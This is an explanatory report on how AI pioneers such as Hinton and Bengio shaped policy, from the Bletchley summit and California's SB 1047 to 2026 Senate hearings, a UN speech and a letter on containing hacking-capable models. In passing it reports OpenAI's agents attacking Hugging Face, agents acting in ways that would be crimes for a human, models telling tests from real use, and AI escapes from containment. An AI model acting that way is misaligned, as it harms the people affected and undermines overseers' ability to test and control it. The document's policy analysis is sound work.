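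A week before the summit, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 21 other experts told governments that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also said that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and that developers should be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Russell complained that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies".

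Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October but did not take the advice. He said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Instead, he promised an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce.

More than a hundred unions, charities and other signatories told Sunak in a letter that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. Another critic, LeCun, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" because he thought their warnings would lead to rules against openly shared models.

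The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio.

Hinton can't have caused all of this, because the money came before his public warning. Company executives had also been in Downing Street before the extinction statement appeared, and Sunak had his own reasons to want Britain at the centre of a new industry. But the statement gave Sunak something to quote, and he could hardly have quoted it if only campaigners had signed it. In his Senate of Canada testimony, Hinton called the summit good and the research group one of the best in the world, but noted that Sunak's government had decided against regulation. In 2024 he told the BBC that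 people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had recommended a universal basic income. The government said it had no plans for one.

### California's SB 1047

A California bill of 2024 tests the second claim better, because legislators and a governor had to say yes or no. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any model then available had used. A developer would have had to do four main things:

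- write and follow a plan to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hire an outside auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

In August Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Elon Musk also supported it. Anthropic, which had obtained several amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

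LeCun argued that rules on research and development would do great damage to the field. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, thought the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot know whether a customer will put it in a blender or a bomb. The comparison works for a model that only does what its user asks, but less well for one that can choose its own methods. Fei-Fei Li was mainly concerned about open models. She feared companies would stop sharing them if they were held responsible for what others built with them, and that university researchers would suffer most. The August amendments partly met this objection by making anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

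The state Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. Hinton and Bengio already supported it, but its opponents had barely organised. By the final vote in late August, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had publicly opposed it. Nine state senators voted no this time. The growth in opposition is the most likely reason for the increase, since Hinton and Bengio supported the bill both times. The bill still passed both houses easily.

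Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Hinton told the Canadian senators that the reasons "aren't quite clear" and suggested that technology companies might have "got to him". In his published reasons, Newsom wrote that a rule based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. This is a real weakness in the bill, but it is a better argument for adding rules on small models than for having none on large ones. Newsom had also worried publicly about a chilling effect on an industry that matters a great deal to California's economy, and nobody outside his office can say how much the lobbying influenced his decision.

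Newsom could easily have defended either decision, because three famous scientists supported the bill and three others opposed it. He chose one of the opponents, Li, to help lead a group advising him on what to do next. The group's June 2025 report nonetheless favoured protecting whistleblowers and making companies disclose more about safety. That September he signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but has no shutdown requirement.

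Newsom signed two more bills in 2026, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither includes a shutdown requirement. The 2024 decision went against the pioneers, but California has since adopted part of what they supported. The later laws are weak evidence that the pioneers' letter had a delayed effect, because by then more capable models had arrived and several companies had softened their opposition.

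### A panel instead of a person

Governments used experts differently for the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Bengio, who chairs the work, makes policy recommendations under his own name, but the report does not make any.

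The report's contributors give it an authority that Bengio alone lacks. Hinton and Russell were senior advisers to the first edition. So were Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks fears of superintelligence are overblown, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in Katja Grace's survey because of its questions on extinction. Deborah Raji, who is known for exposing racial bias in face recognition, helped write the interim version.

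Goldman's reasoning about independent experts explains why this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic on the panel would let 80 percent of true statements about AI risk pass without objection, but only 30 percent of false ones. The sceptic would then be about 2.7 times as likely to pass a true statement as a false one (0.8 ÷ 0.3), so their approval is evidence that a statement is true. A panel's value therefore depends on members who are willing to object. A member who approves whatever the chair writes adds no evidence, like the follower in Goldman's example who believes whatever a guru says.

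When contributors disagree, the report describes the disagreement. The interim version printed an objection from an advisory panel member who thought its language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The 2026 edition noted that experts differed widely on how likely a loss of control was. It judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause one, though they were improving in relevant ways, and reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

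The report is much milder than Hinton's warning. A government can rely on it more safely, since people who disagree with Hinton helped to check it, but it also gives the government less guidance on what to do. Officials who act early may choose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those who wait for proof may act too late. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma". A panel that works from published research is also slow. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not cover the attack.

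Governments that support an expert panel are not bound by its findings. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was written for a summit in Paris in February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, and the United States did not back the report's second edition, although it had backed the first.

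### A ban on superintelligence, and a hearing in Ottawa

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the far-right broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually joined them, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

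No government adopted the proposed ban on superintelligence, which was far more definite than the extinction statement of 2023 but still left a good deal open. Scientists disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous, so a ban that ends only when they reach consensus could last indefinitely. Its supporters may be happy with that, but legislators would have to decide whose agreement counts.

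Hinton's view of what governments can do seemed to shift. Four months after signing, he told the Canadian senators, "I don't believe in slowing it down", because AI has too many good uses for a slowdown to be possible. That is compatible with wanting to ban superintelligence, since a ban need not slow down everything else. But *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he had joined calls for a slowdown.

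The hearing in Ottawa took place on 26 February 2026, as part of a committee study of AI's effects on Canada. The chair, Rosemary Moodie, introduced Hinton by saying "we'll call him the 'Godfather of AI'". He appeared alone on the first panel. His colleague David Duvenaud was on the second with Raji and the head of a Canadian AI safety group.

On AI itself, Hinton said companies should have to test chatbots thoroughly before releasing them in Canada and report the results. He wanted it to be a crime to release one without extensive tests of whether it encourages suicide. He also wanted the government to pay for far more research on controlling AI, which he thought occupied 1 percent of AI researchers or fewer. Canada is too small to impose rules on American companies by itself, so he suggested an alliance with Europe and other middle-sized powers. He reasoned that the companies would not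 want to make a separate chatbot for each market.

The senators also asked Hinton about the security of data held by American companies, what kind of people his students should become, a guaranteed income, and a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose perpetrator had worried an AI company before the attack. When he said he was testifying about policy as an amateur, Senator Gigi Osler replied that nobody at the table "would call you an amateur at anything". The reply was kind, but it blurred the distinction he had just drawn between his expertise and his views on policy. Hinton did not always keep to that distinction himself. He told the committee, without offering evidence, that it seemed likely the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had really been collecting data to corrupt elections.

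The committee had no bill on the subject before it, so the hearing could not decide a vote. It does show that experts do not always take up a government's offer to hear from them. When Paulette Senior asked whether the government had consulted him on its forthcoming AI strategy, Hinton said it had given him opportunities but he had been too busy, adding, "That's my fault."

### Washington in September 2026

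The warnings, the incidents and the lobbying all reached the US Congress in the same month. Their order helps to separate them.

| September 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of extinction |
| 9 | News breaks that Bernie Sanders will hold a briefing for senators; OpenAI urges Congress to pass a safety law |
| 10 | News breaks of a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety |
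| 16 | Hinton and two others brief senators; Rand Paul blocks a "kill switch" bill |
| 23 | Sanders and Greg Casar unveil a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 29 | Negotiators say the bipartisan talks have stalled |

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, organised the briefing after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra would speak privately with senators from both parties for an hour, and that no AI company would speak. In 2023 the Senate had invited executives to its AI forums and asked them what rules they could accept.

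Private meetings leave little evidence of their effect, but the choice of speakers shows that the senators who attended heard only part of the range of expert opinion. All three speakers were worried about AI, and LeCun was not among them. Sanders already knew Hinton's views, having discussed AI with him in public at Georgetown University in November 2025. Cotra had the most direct knowledge of the recent events, because she had investigated the attack, but Hinton drew the headlines. As he left, he warned that Congress had perhaps a year to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*.

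The same day, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to pass a bill giving the government the power to shut down dangerous AI systems. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it. Paul said Congress needed more facts and asked whether every search engine would need a switch. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) notes that Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction had been quoted on the Senate floor. But Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run, so both sides could have cited him.

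The more serious attempt was a bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. It would have given AI developers a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophes. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

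LaCasse attributes the bill largely to Coxon's resignation, but the report LaCasse relies on is more cautious. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) wrote that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, but described the bill as already in progress. Cruz said the bill was about biological and nuclear threats, which are not the dangers Coxon or Hinton had stressed. The resignation probably made the bill more urgent without being the reason for it.

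Lobbying is a third explanation. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the day after Coxon's post and asked them to act. The Next Web points out that the company wanted rules based on requirements it says it already meets, while a political fund financed by its president was spending against state regulation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI supported the bill more than any other company did. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry regulate itself. There was still no agreement by 29 September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

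Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to what the pioneers requested in October 2025. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pioneers had asked for a ban that could be lifted. They plausibly influenced the bill, since Sanders had listened to Hinton for almost a year. But he announced it in the days after Coxon's post, and it has not become law.

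### The Security Council and the containment letter

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in the week Sanders unveiled the bill. He opened with the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human", and did not mention his prizes. Bengio then asked for much more than attention:

- developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy
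- governments should license the most advanced AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power
- developers should have to carry liability insurance
- countries should agree on a definition of an AI incident and on a shared way to report one

Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful even if regulators missed something, because insurers charge riskier customers more. It suits ordinary accidents better than extinction, which no insurer could pay for.

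Bengio's speech shows that a pioneer can address the UN Security Council, but that action does not automatically follow. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China, both home to companies that would have to comply, can each veto them. Bengio was also adding to calls that others had made. He said he was encouraged that the UN Secretary-General and many national leaders had already called for control of advanced AI that week, and AI executives were at the UN making similar appeals.

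On 13 October Hinton and Bengio signed a letter with about 400 other scientists. It asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record every failure. Companies would report each escape to this body, which would eventually make it public. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told Nichols that the group drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

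This letter depends less on the pioneers' reputations than the earlier ones did. Someone can support it without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun's complaint that AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity is a good argument for containment standards. The letter also draws on people whose job is keeping software contained. The idea predates the letter, since Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed an international "technology stability board" two weeks earlier, with incident reporting among its tasks.

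### Whether pioneers open doors and settle votes

The best evidence that pioneers get access to policymakers comes from before the incidents. In July 2023, three years before the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Amodei. A few months later, governments that agreed on little else accepted Bengio as chair of their report. They might have commissioned it anyway, but an unknown scientist would have found it harder to win the confidence of both the US and Chinese governments.

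By 2026, people without the pioneers' reputations could also get the attention of Congress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Coxon got a response without testifying. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post on X. A famous name seems to matter most before anything has gone wrong, because after an incident legislators also want to hear from people who know what happened.

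Alarming warnings can also make politicians less willing to listen. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The remark was about Coxon, but Hinton's predictions are almost as extreme.

There is no clear case of the pioneers deciding a vote. SB 1047 was their best chance, since three of them supported a fairly mild bill that the legislature had already passed, but the governor vetoed it. California was also an unusually hard test, because no state has more to lose from upsetting AI companies. The pioneers may have changed a few legislators' votes without changing the outcome, but the vote totals cannot show whether they did.

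Governments have been more willing to fund research than to pass the laws the pioneers want. Britain paid for a research institute, and Canada and Germany are backing Bengio's LawZero. Few people oppose research funding, whereas a licence requirement or a ban would stop companies from doing something they want to do.

Before the November elections, House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI with the power to summon witnesses. The anonymous Democrat who distrusted extreme predictions liked the idea because the committee's staff could learn about AI so that other members' staff would not have to. If many legislators think that way, the people who choose the committee's witnesses will strongly influence what Congress believes.
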